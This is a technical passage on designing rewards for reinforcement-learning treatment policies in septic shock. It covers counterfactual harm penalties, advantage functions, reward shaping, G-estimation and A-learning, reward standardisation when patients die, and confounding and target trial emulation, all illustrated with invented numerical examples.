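Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a dose-response model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, based on randomised trials, with zero dose as the default. A heavy penalty ($\lambda = 100$) lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They estimate that a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing 2% of the benefit to symptoms. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on observed outcomes will favour needlessly harmful treatments after some change in how the treatments work.

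Whether a treatment harms a patient depends on that patient's outcomes both with and without it, and even a perfect trial shows only one of the two. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the example of a treatment with 49% recovery, against 21% without it. Only patients who would recover untreated can be harmed, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 21%. For the woman in shock, with survival chances of 45% and 40%, the chance of harm from vasopressin could be anything from 0 to 40%. Richens and colleagues get single figures by assuming that the causal model is known and, in their theory, that there are no hidden confounders. Combining trial data with patient records can narrow the range. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the lower limit on harm rises only if the drug is beneficial on average for patients whose doctors would give it and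 harmful on average for those whose doctors would not, or the reverse.

Dawid and Senn object on ethical grounds that treating whenever the conditional average effect is positive maximises recoveries, so any rule that decides differently loses some. Suppose adding vasopressin to norepinephrine saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10, raising survival from 0.40 to 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$ the combination's score is $0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$, below the 0.40 for norepinephrine alone. The program withholds vasopressin, and five more patients in every hundred die. A defender can answer that the penalty is deliberate, because deaths caused by a doctor are worse than deaths caused by a disease. The penalty is easiest to accept as a tie-breaker between treatments with equal survival, where it causes no extra deaths.

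Having more than two treatments also creates a problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example that ranks six outcomes from death (1) to full cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes by rank |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

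However the outcomes pair up, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no antibiotics, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones. A program that used the previous treatment as its reference, and switched whenever benefit was at least as likely as harm, would therefore cycle from no antibiotics to strong to weak and back to none. Comparing averages gives no reason to switch, because the average rank is 3.5 for all three.

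Gelman and Mikhaeil make a related complaint in *Russian roulette* (2024). One gun kills with probability 1/6, the other with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent and a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the other, the safer gun scores $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac67 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac{3}{42}$ and the more dangerous one scores $\tfrac56 \times \tfrac17 = \tfrac{5}{42}$, so the rule picks the more dangerous gun.

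Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the absurd result comes from the weights. With the same numbers, a judge might reasonably release a defendant without bail, because bail that causes a new offence seems worse than release that fails to prevent one. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if we define them over all of a person's potential outcomes, including the unseen ones. When we translate the preferences back into rankings of visible outcomes, the rankings depend on which options are on offer and can be circular.

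This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't make harm measurable. Koch and colleagues describe the largest class of counterfactual utilities whose averages can be determined from data. Each utility in this class is a sum with a separate term for the outcome under each treatment. The harm penalty is outside the class because it depends on the combination of a patient's outcomes under different treatments.

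### Replaying the same patient

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, supply the missing link between a patient's outcomes by assumption. From the records they estimate $p_j$, the probability that a patient in a given state on a given treatment moves next to state $j$. The model adds a random number $g_j$, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and moves the patient to

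$$s' = \arg\max_j \{\log p_j + g_j\}$$

The $g_j$ represent the patient's luck. To simulate her stay under the other treatment, the program draws values of $g_j$ that fit what actually happened, keeps them fixed, and swaps in the other treatment's probabilities. Unlike an ordinary outcome model, this method uses what happened to her after the decision.

Data cannot confirm what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Oberst and Sontag construct two models that give the same outcome probabilities under every treatment, but for the same observed patient, one predicts outcome 3 under the alternative treatment and the other predicts outcome 4. They choose between such models by requiring *counterfactual stability*. If the observed outcome was $i$ and the alternative treatment changes the probability of each outcome $k$ from $p_k$ to $p'_k$, the model may predict a different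 outcome $j$ only if $p'_j/p_j$ is greater than $p'_i/p_i$.

With two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, which means that a treatment that raises average survival never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This is a strong assumption to make about a drug. A designer who used this model to calculate counterfactual harm for survival would therefore assign zero harm to treatment 2 in the earlier example, even though it kills a fifth of those who take it.

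With more than two outcomes, stability may be too weak. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives the example of a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better and best result from 20%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 20% and 60%. Even if doctors are sure that the treatment makes nobody worse, stability does not rule out that a patient who got the "better" result without it would have got the bad one with it. The paper also shows that the Gumbel model is not the only one that satisfies stability, so accepting the assumption still leaves a range of answers.

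Oberst and Sontag propose using replays to find faults. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and hid blood glucose and diabetes from the learning program. The resulting policy was much worse than the simulated doctors' policy, but standard evaluation methods and the replays both rated it better. The replays also identified the 10% of patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. In the records, stopping treatment when the other vital signs were normal usually led to discharge, so the model had learned to predict a quick recovery. A clinician reading that chart could spot the error, whereas a reward built from the same replay would have taught the program to repeat it.

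More recent work calculates ranges over many causal models. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares policies under the least favourable model. In its sepsis environment, policies built from these ranges had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for Gumbel policies. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. They keep the stability assumption and also assume that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay. Without these assumptions, the ranges tend to be loose, or to run uselessly from 0 to 1.

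A designer can use information learned after a treatment decision without rerunning the patient's case. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) subtract from the return a baseline that includes such information. They prove that this adds no bias if the later information is independent of the action, given the information available to the program at the time. The result of a blood culture taken before the decision but reported two days later might qualify. The next lactate reading would not, because vasopressin may have changed it, and a baseline that included it would remove part of the drug's effect. In hospital records, even the culture result is not independent of the treatment if the doctors already suspected the microbe and treated accordingly.

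### Fixing the reference and writing it down

Designers should choose the reference treatment before they see any results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can often get whichever answer they want. For the woman in shock, the procedure might go like this.

1. Write down the decision and what would happen without the program. Here the decision is whether to add vasopressin in the next four hours, and otherwise her doctors would follow their own judgement.
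2. Describe the reference precisely enough that two people reading the same chart would name the same treatment. "Norepinephrine alone, adjusted to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg, for four hours" will do. "Standard care" won't. If the reference is a model of clinicians' behaviour, record which hospitals and years it comes from.
3. Count how many patients received the reference at each level of severity, and report the smallest count and the largest weight. Decide in advance how few is too few, and what the program does below that number. It could make no recommendation, or use a different reference for those patients.
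4. State what the program does when the interval for an effect includes zero, and why that fallback is safe for these patients. A clinician should sign off on this, because it is a medical judgement.
5. If the reward penalises harm to individuals, list the assumptions that link each patient's outcomes, and report the full range of harm that the data allow without them.
6. Repeat the whole analysis with a second reference that favours the other treatment when evidence is weak. If the first was norepinephrine alone, the second could be guideline care with a stated dose for adding vasopressin.

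The two runs are best compared by the treatment they recommend for each patient. Their average rewards will differ anyway, because they measure effects against different references. If both runs recommend vasopressin for a patient, the choice between these two references made no difference to her. For patients on whom the runs disagree, it is best to report how many there are and how ill they are, and to leave the decision to their doctors.

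## Adding up effects over a sequence of decisions

For a single decision, subtracting a reference outcome doesn't change the ranking of treatments, because it lowers every treatment's reward by the same amount. But the woman in septic shock needs a new treatment decision every four hours, and each treatment affects how ill she is at the next decision. Her condition at that point determines the next reference outcome the program subtracts. The total subtracted over the sequence can therefore differ between treatments, which can change their ranking.

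### How illness can raise the score

Let $r(s,a)$ be the outcome at each step and $b(s)$ the outcome expected under the reference in state $s$. If the reward is $r - b$, a policy $\pi$ that starts from state $s_0$ has the value

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - b(s_t)\big)\Big] = V^{\pi}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t)\Big]$$

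where $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the policy's value under the original reward. The amount subtracted at the first step, $b(s_0)$, is the same for every policy. The later amounts depend on which states the policy leads to. A policy can therefore score higher by improving outcomes, or by steering patients into states where the reference does badly.

Suppose a stable patient faces two decisions, with no discounting. She scores 10 at the first step whatever her doctors do. If they give a preventive treatment at that step, she stays stable and scores 10 again at the second. If they withhold it, she falls ill and scores 2 at the second step on the reference treatment or 6 on active treatment.

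| Plan | Outcomes | Total outcome | Reference outcomes subtracted | Summed immediate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10, then 10 | 20 | 10 + 10 | 0 |
| Withhold, then treat actively | 10, then 6 | 16 | 10 + 2 | 4 |

Prevention is better by four points, but a program trained on the summed effects would withhold it, let the patient fall ill, and then receive four points for treating a preventable illness. With a discount factor $\gamma$, prevention scores 0 and withholding it scores $4\gamma$, so the program makes the same mistake unless $\gamma = 0$.

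Changing the reference treatment doesn't solve this. Prevention's lead in the summed effects is $4 - (b_{\text{stable}} - b_{\text{ill}})$, which is its true lead of 4 minus the drop in the reference outcome when the patient falls ill. If the reference is usual care, under which half of ill patients get active treatment, $b_{\text{ill}}$ is 4 and prevention's sum is still two points lower. Even if the reference is active treatment, the two plans only tie.

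In septic shock, a program rewarded for a drug's immediate effect could learn to delay treatment. Suppose vasopressin raises blood pressure over the next four hours by 5 mm Hg in mild shock and by 15 mm Hg in deep shock. The program can then get a larger reward by letting the shock deepen before adding the drug. The prognosis-adjusted reward has the same weakness, because it also subtracts a quantity that falls as the patient gets sicker.

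Immediate effects are still worth estimating because a clinician can use them to judge whether today's treatment helped today. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025), for example, models "proximal" effects, the effects of treatment on the outcome at the same occasion. But their sum is the effect of the whole course only if today's treatment doesn't change tomorrow's reference outcome.

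### Measuring each effect to the end

The repair is to measure what a treatment does to all later outcomes, with the reference in charge from the next step on. This requires a reference *policy*, $\pi_0$, which gives a treatment in every state the patient might reach. Write $V_0(s)$ for the expected total under $\pi_0$ from state $s$, and $Q_0(s,a)$ for its Q-function, in which $\pi_0$ takes over after $a$. The long-run effect of $a$ is then

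$$A_0(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) - V_0(s)$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *advantage* of $a$ over $\pi_0$.

In the example, the reference policy withholds prevention and gives the reference treatment for the illness, for a total of 12. Prevention followed by the reference policy gives a total of 20, so the long-run effect of prevention is 8. The patient is then stable and has nothing to gain at the second step, so the effects sum to 8. In the other plan, withholding prevention has no effect relative to the reference policy, but active treatment then adds 4, so the effects sum to 4. The two plans' totals were 20 and 16, so each sum equals the plan's total minus the reference policy's 12.

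This works for any number of steps. On average, the long-run effect at step $t$ equals $r_t + \gamma V_0(s_{t+1}) - V_0(s_t)$. When we add these up over $T$ steps, the $V_0$ added at one step cancels the $V_0$ subtracted at the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\,r_t + \gamma V_0(s_{t+1}) - V_0(s_t)\,\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \;-\; V_0(s_0)$$

$V_0$ is zero at the end, because a patient with no steps left has no future rewards. The only term left to subtract is $V_0(s_0)$, which no policy can change. Maximising the sum of long-run effects therefore also maximises the original total.

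Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result, now known as the performance difference lemma. Their version averages the effects, using discounted weights that add up to one, instead of taking a discounted sum, so it has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the form for a fixed number of steps, which fits the two-step example.

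The lemma averages the effects over the states that patients reach under the *new* policy, but hospital records contain the states that patients reached under their clinicians' decisions. Suppose the clinicians in the example followed the reference policy, so that every patient in the records was first stable and then ill. A new policy gives prevention, and would give active treatment to anyone who fell ill. Its effects add up to $8 + 4 = 12$ when averaged over the recorded states. The true gain is only 8, because patients who get prevention never fall ill and so never receive the active treatment that accounts for the other 4.

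Kakade and Langford describe this mismatch and suggest changing policies gradually, by following the new policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old one otherwise. The gain in the example is then $12\alpha - 4\alpha^2$. The estimate from the recorded states is nearly right for small $\alpha$ but 50% too high at $\alpha = 1$.

Picking the treatment with the highest long-run effect at each step is also a mistake. Suppose a biopsy lowers the outcome by one point but makes possible a targeted drug that raises it by three, and the reference policy never prescribes that drug. The biopsy's long-run effect is −1 because the reference policy would not use the result, so a program that evaluates each decision separately will skip the biopsy. A program that maximises the sum of the effects will order the biopsy and then give the drug, for a total of +2.

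### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

A related result tells designers what they may safely add to a reward. In *reward shaping*, a designer gives extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

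where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function of the patient's state. They also proved that any other kind of addition can lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the problem. Subtracting $b(s)$ provides only half of this formula. The missing half is the credit $\gamma\,b(s')$ for the state in which the treatment leaves the patient.

Adding that credit to the immediate effects in the example gives 10 for prevention and 6 for withholding, which is the correct four-point difference. The potential must be zero once the episode is over. Otherwise, each patient's total includes a leftover amount that depends on the state in which they end. The long-run effect is the special case in which $\Phi$ is $V_0$.

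This means that if the program computes its reward from the recorded outcome and next state, as $r + \gamma\hat V_0(s') - \hat V_0(s)$, the estimate $\hat V_0$ can be badly wrong without changing which policy is best, although a poor estimate may make learning slower and noisier. Designers lose this safeguard if they instead predict the whole effect as $\hat Q_0(s,a) - \hat V_0(s)$, because an error in $\hat Q_0$ can favour one treatment over another. Confounding produces this kind of error. When the reward uses the recorded outcome and next state, confounding can enter only during learning, as with any measured reward.

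*Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a sepsis system that comes close to this form. The team trained a network to score each patient on a scale $d$ from about 0 (healthy) to 1 (near death), and tried a reward of $0.375\,(d(s) - d(s'))$ for each step from state $s$ to $s'$. The final reward was −15 for death and up to +15 for survival, with less for patients who left at higher risk. Over a whole stay the step rewards nearly cancel, adding up to at most about 0.375 in either direction, so in theory they should hardly affect the best policy.

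In practice, the policy learned with rewards only at the end of the stay recommended no treatment in 53% of states, while the policy learned with the change-in-risk reward did so in 18%. The figure for clinicians was 28%. Since the step rewards are so small, the difference between the two policies probably comes mostly from how the program learns from limited data. Nanayakkara and colleagues don't claim that either policy is better, because estimating a new policy's performance from old records (off-policy evaluation) is unreliable in critical care and depends on the reward chosen.

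Their second reward multiplied the change in risk by ten and added a penalty of $0.25\,d(s')$ whenever $d(s')$ was above 0.5. The penalty applies at each step that a patient remains very ill. It can change which policy is best because it isn't a difference of potentials.

### Blips: the same idea in biostatistics

Biostatisticians have studied these contrasts under other names, and they call a policy a *dynamic treatment regime*. Papers by Susan Murphy in 2003 and James Robins in 2004 laid much of the groundwork. Their methods estimate the difference between treatments directly, without first predicting the full outcome under each.

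Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define the *blip-to-reference* function as the effect of giving treatment $a$ at one decision and the reference ever after, compared with giving the reference from that decision on:

$$\delta(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a,\text{ then reference}) - Y(\text{reference throughout}) \mid H=h,\, A=a\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the patient's history so far and $Y$ is the final outcome, which in the example is the total over both steps. The treatment is called a "blip" because it is given once and followed by the reference treatment. Under the assumptions below, this quantity equals the long-run effect defined earlier when the reference policy always gives the reference treatment.

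Subtracting a patient's blips from her recorded outcome leaves the outcome she could expect on the reference alone. In the example, a patient who got prevention had a total of 20 and a blip of 8, which leaves 12. A patient who fell ill and got active treatment had a total of 16 and a blip of 4, which also leaves 12.

*G-estimation* uses this to estimate the blips from records. If the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, then among patients with the same history, the remainder should not depend on which treatment they got. The method searches for blip values that make this true. Suppose we already know that the blip for treating the illness is 4, and we guess 5 for prevention. The remainder is then 15 for patients who got prevention and 12 for the others, so the guess is too low. Only a guess of 8 makes both remainders 12. If doctors had reserved prevention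 for patients who were healthier in unrecorded ways, the remainders should differ, but the method would still choose the blip that made them equal, and its estimate would be wrong.

The reference can also be a policy instead of a fixed treatment. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020) uses blips that assume a chosen target policy makes every decision after the current one. The method estimates how patients in the records would have fared under that policy by subtracting from each outcome the blips of the treatments the patient received and adding the blips of the treatments the policy would have given.

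*A-learning*, short for advantage learning, uses an optimal policy for the later decisions instead. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, explain why a contrast is enough. With two treatments, coded 0 for the reference and 1 for the alternative, we can always write the Q-function of the best policy as

$$Q(h,a) = m(h) + a\,C(h)$$

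The term $m(h)$ is the expected outcome if the patient gets the reference now. It contains her whole prognosis but does not affect the choice, which depends only on whether $C(h)$ is above zero.

A-learning starts from the last decision and works backwards. In the example, the contrast at the second step is 4 for an ill patient and 0 for a stable one. The method then corrects each recorded outcome for any poor treatment that came later. A patient who fell ill and got only the reference treatment had a total of 12, so the method adds the 4 points she missed, which gives 16. The total for a patient who got prevention stays at 20. The contrast for prevention at the first step is therefore $20 - 16 = 4$.

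If the model for $C$ is right, this needs only one of the models for $m$ and the propensity to be right as well. *Q-learning* models the whole Q-function and needs every part of that model to be right at every step. Wang and Tom show that even when a straight-line model is exactly right for the last decision, it generally fails for the one before, because choosing the better of two treatments puts a kink in the expected outcome. When the full model is right, though, Q-learning makes better use of the data, at least for a single decision.

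The same kink makes it hard to measure the uncertainty in an early contrast. Suppose a later treatment has no effect in some patients, but small samples make the estimated effect +1 or −1 with equal probability. A program that assumes these patients will get whichever option looks better counts a gain of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its estimated benefit averages 0.5 when the true benefit is zero. Song, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, explain that ordinary confidence intervals for earlier decisions fail here. They propose a penalty that identifies patients for whom the later treatment makes no difference. Long-run effects measured against a fixed reference policy avoid this problem, because calculating them doesn't involve choosing the best later treatment.

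### Counting the future twice

The contrast $C$ already assumes the best possible care after the current decision, so it is the right quantity for choosing a treatment but a bad reward to add up over time. Here are the sums for the two plans when each quantity is the reward at every step.

| Reward at each step | Prevent | Withhold, then treat actively | Lead for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome itself | 20 | 16 | 4 |
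| Immediate effect | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Long-run effect, reference policy afterwards | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimal contrast, best policy afterwards | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Minus the regret | 0 | −4 | 4 |

With the optimal contrast, the two plans tie at 4. Prevention gets a reward of 4 at the first step because it leads to 20 and withholding leads to 16. But that 16 already includes the benefit of active treatment for the illness, and the program rewards the same benefit again at the second step. If active treatment scored 7 instead of 6, prevention would get 3 and withholding 5, so the program would choose the worse plan.

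The last row uses Murphy's *regret*, the expected loss from giving a treatment other than the best one. Like the optimal contrast, it assumes the best care afterwards, but it compares each treatment with the best one instead of with the reference. The sums therefore telescope to the plan's value minus the best policy's value. Regret is hard to model directly because one has to know the best treatment first, so the review *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) suggests that it may be easier to model blips against no treatment, still assuming the best care afterwards.

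*Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) notes that the best policy gives the treatment with the largest optimal contrast at each decision. A designer who has estimated these contrasts therefore doesn't need a reinforcement learning program to add them up. If the software requires a reward, using the contrasts as rewards with a discount factor of zero gives the same policy.

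### Estimating differences between Q-functions

Recent work brings these ideas into reinforcement learning with many steps and a reward at each one. Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, estimate

$$\tau^{\pi}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s,1) - Q^{\pi}(s,0)$$

for any policy $\pi$ that takes over after the current decision. For each patient they predict two things from her state alone, namely her future total and the probability that her doctors treat her. They subtract each prediction from what happened, and then find the function $\tau$ that best explains the leftover outcome by the leftover treatment.

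The advantage is that errors in these predictions mostly affect $\tau$ as products, so if each prediction is off by about a tenth, the resulting error is closer to a hundredth. The estimate still depends on a forecast of what happens after the next step, but an error in that forecast cancels if it is the same for both treatments. A forecast that underestimates outcomes only for patients who got vasopressin would bias the estimate substantially.

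A second version replaces the forecast with the patient's recorded later rewards, corrected for later treatments that differ from the policy's. It avoids modelling the distant future but is noisier. Cao and Zhou found sizable improvements from the one-step version in their experiments. Both versions assume that doctors chose treatments based only on the recorded state.

The difference between two outcomes can also be simpler than the outcomes themselves. Cao and Zhou cite work on hospital discharge that ranks patients by how much another day in hospital would lower their risk of readmission, rather than by how high that risk is. A feature that raises the risk by the same amount under both choices cancels out of the difference.

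The program may still need such features when it plans ahead. Cao and Zhou prove that planning can fail if the program merges all states with the same difference. For example, treatment may make no difference to a patient who has recovered or to one who is certain to die. The difference is zero in both states, but the program must distinguish them to plan for recovery. Summing the immediate effects failed in the prevention example for the same reason.

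Effects are harder to estimate over long sequences of decisions. Suppose doctors add vasopressin for 10% of the remaining patients at each four-hour review. After 18 reviews, or three days, only 15% of patients are still on norepinephrine alone, and they are probably the healthiest. "Norepinephrine alone until discharge" is therefore a poor reference policy, even if norepinephrine alone is a sensible reference for the next four hours. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that methods for estimating individual effects over time suffer from this "curse of horizon". It proposes a Q-function estimator that assumes the patient's current state contains everything relevant about the past.

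Cao and Zhou point out that estimation is considerably simpler when the reference policy is the clinicians' own behaviour, because every patient in the records was treated that way. The total of a patient's recorded later rewards is already a fair sample of what happens when she gets today's treatment and usual care afterwards, so no forecast is needed. But the effects must be re-estimated whenever the clinicians' habits change.

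### When death ends the sum

Wang and Tom's tutorial assumes that nobody dies during follow-up. In septic shock many patients do, and a patient who dies has fewer steps over which to add up rewards. If the reward subtracts something at every step, an earlier death means that less is subtracted in total.

Suppose a patient scores 0.5 for each interval she is alive, and the reference treatment would give her the same score. Her immediate effects on the reference treatment are all zero, and the program also records zero for every interval after she dies. Ten intervals of life on the reference treatment therefore score no better than death after two. Long-run effects avoid this problem. If the reference policy would have kept her alive for ten intervals, a treatment that leads to death after two loses eight intervals, or four points.

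*Standardising* the reward makes matters worse. Programmers often subtract the mean reward $\mu$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ to keep the numbers in a range that suits neural networks, and at least one published treatment-effect system does so. For a patient with $T$ steps, the undiscounted total becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - T\mu\Big)$$

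If every patient had the same number of steps, $T\mu$ would be the same for everyone and do no harm. But when death ends the episode, a patient who dies early avoids most of the subtraction. Suppose the same patient has 0.5 per step, and the mean and standard deviation across all patients are both 1.

| Course | Raw total | Standardised total | Standardised, continued to ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
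| Lives for ten steps | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Dies after two steps | 1 | −1 | −9 |

The patient's standardised reward is −0.5 for each step she lives, so the program scores higher if she dies early. The patients at risk are those with below-average rewards, who are the sickest under most clinical scores. For patients who are doing well, standardising favours longer stays. A patient who earns 1.5 per step before standardising gets +0.5 afterwards, which adds up to +5 if she stays in hospital for ten steps but only +1 if she goes home after two, so the program learns to delay her discharge.

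Standardising a treatment-effect reward also means that the reference treatment no longer earns zero. If the mean effect is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, it earns −0.5 at every step.

The simplest fix is to divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. This scales every total by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If the software has to subtract a mean, the designer can continue every episode to the same length, as in the last column of the table. A dead patient then gets a raw score of zero for each missing step, which becomes −1 after standardising. This restores the original four-point difference. Patients who go home also need a score for the missing steps, and it should reflect how well they are likely to be doing, or the program will treat discharge like death.

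Another option is a large penalty for death. In the table it would have to exceed four standardised points, and in a real system it has to exceed the most a patient could lose by staying alive. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' second reward, death loses 15 points and a patient who stays at a risk of 0.8 loses 0.2 points per step, so it would take 75 steps for the risk penalty to add up to 15 points. That is probably enough for most stays, but if the risk penalty were five times as heavy, it would take only 15 steps.

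Standardising separately within each severity group brings back the prevention problem because it subtracts a lower mean for sicker patients, even though it might seem fairer to the sickest. A designer can catch both errors before using any patient data by testing the reward on the two-step prevention example and on a pair of patients who differ only in that one dies early. In each case, the course with the better total outcome should also have the higher total reward.

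## Estimating the effect when sicker patients get more treatment

Most of the examples so far started from known treatment effects. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from records with confounding by indication.

### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Here is an invented database of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived | Difference (points) |
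|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | +10 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) | +5 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 410 (82%) | −15 |

The treatment helps both severity groups, yet treated patients as a whole did 15 points worse than untreated ones. This is because four in five treated patients were severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients. To adjust for severity, we take the difference between treated and untreated patients within each group and average the two differences, weighted by group size. This gives $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$ points in favour of treatment.

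Suppose a designer builds the reward on the crude figure. The reward is then −0.15 for treating any patient and zero for withholding treatment, so the program learns never to treat. The average reward would rise from −0.075 under the doctors who produced the records to zero, but survival would fall from 74.5% to 70%, which is 45 more deaths per thousand patients. If everyone got the treatment, survival would be 77.5%.

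Few designers would leave out severity altogether, but measuring it badly, or using an outcome model too simple to account for it properly, causes a milder form of the same error.

A prediction model's estimates can also include the effects of treatment without anyone noticing. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) discusses a model that other researchers built to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because asthmatics with pneumonia went straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics might have lost the care that was protecting them. If a reward used this model for the reference outcome, intensive care would look useless for asthmatics, because the prediction meant to represent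 their outcome without intensive care already includes its benefit.

### What has to be true of the records

Adjustment needs the two conditions introduced earlier, no unrecorded confounding and support, and a third called *consistency*. Together they turn a potential outcome into something a designer can compute:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid S=s\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid S=s, A=a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s, A=a\,]$$

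The first equality requires no unrecorded confounding. Among patients with the same record, those who got treatment $a$ must have the same prospects under $a$ as those who didn't. The second requires consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome of a patient who got $a$ is the outcome $Y(a)$ that the designer has in mind. Support ensures that the right-hand side has patients to average over.

Hospital records often violate consistency. Zhao points out that a recorded action may be a treatment order rather than its delivery, so a patient whose infusion started three hours late counts as treated from the time of the order. If the records label every dose of vasopressin as "vasopressin", the estimated effect is for the mix of doses the hospital used. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, add the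 condition that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which fails when two patients need the last free ventilator.

Developers can introduce unrecorded confounding when they clean the data. A worried doctor orders a lactate test, so a missing lactate value suggests that nobody was worried. Zhao warns that filling in missing values can erase this signal. Schulam and Saria's model, which follows patients in continuous time, requires that the timing of measurements carry no extra information about the patient's condition, but nurses check patients more often when they look unwell.

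The pneumonia example also shows how support can fail. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the records contain no asthmatics who went without it, and adding asthma to the model's inputs cannot supply the missing comparison. (The discussion of reference treatments covered the case where a few such patients exist.)

Designers can check some of these assumptions better than others. They can count how many similar patients received each treatment, and comparing orders with infusion-pump logs would reveal some failures of consistency. The absence of unrecorded confounding is the only assumption they cannot check in the data at all.

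### Describing the trial that the records should imitate

Epidemiologists often begin by describing the randomised trial they would run if they could, then use the records to imitate it as closely as possible. Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this approach, called *target trial emulation*, in 2016. For the woman in septic shock, the description might look like this.

| Part of the trial | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
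|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in septic shock, on norepinephrine for at least four hours, with no vasopressin so far | Including patients who have already survived several days on the drug |
| Time zero | The first four-hour review at which the patient is eligible | Starting the clock at different moments for the two groups |
| Strategies | Start vasopressin at this review at a stated dose, or continue norepinephrine alone for four hours; usual care afterwards | Comparing "ever treated" with "never treated" |
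| Outcome | Alive 28 days after time zero | Following one group for longer than the other |
| Adjustment | Reasons for treatment that also predict survival, recorded before time zero | Adjusting for the results of treatment |

A trial can only enrol patients using information available at enrolment, which rules out some common ways of selecting data. For example, *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) included patients who stayed in intensive care for between 30 and 60 hours, but nobody knows on admission how long a patient will stay. If a drug keeps some patients alive past 30 hours, or gets others home sooner, this filter removes different kinds of patients from the treated and untreated groups.

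Counting survival from a time before treatment begins can make a useless drug look beneficial. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first 12 hours, before anyone receives the drug. At hour 12, doctors give it to a random half of the 900 survivors, and 30% of each half die later. If the records are then sorted by whether patients ever got the drug, survival is 70% among the 450 treated patients. The "untreated" group contains the other 450 plus all 100 early deaths, so its survival is only 57%, and the drug appears to raise survival by 13 percentage points.

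This is *immortal time bias*. The treated patients had to survive the first 12 hours to get the drug. One remedy is to start follow-up at hour 12 and compare the two groups of 450, which gives 70% survival for both. Another is to start follow-up at admission and compare the strategies "give the drug at hour 12 to anyone still alive" and "never give it". The 100 early deaths are compatible with both strategies, so they count in both. Each strategy then has a survival rate of $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$.

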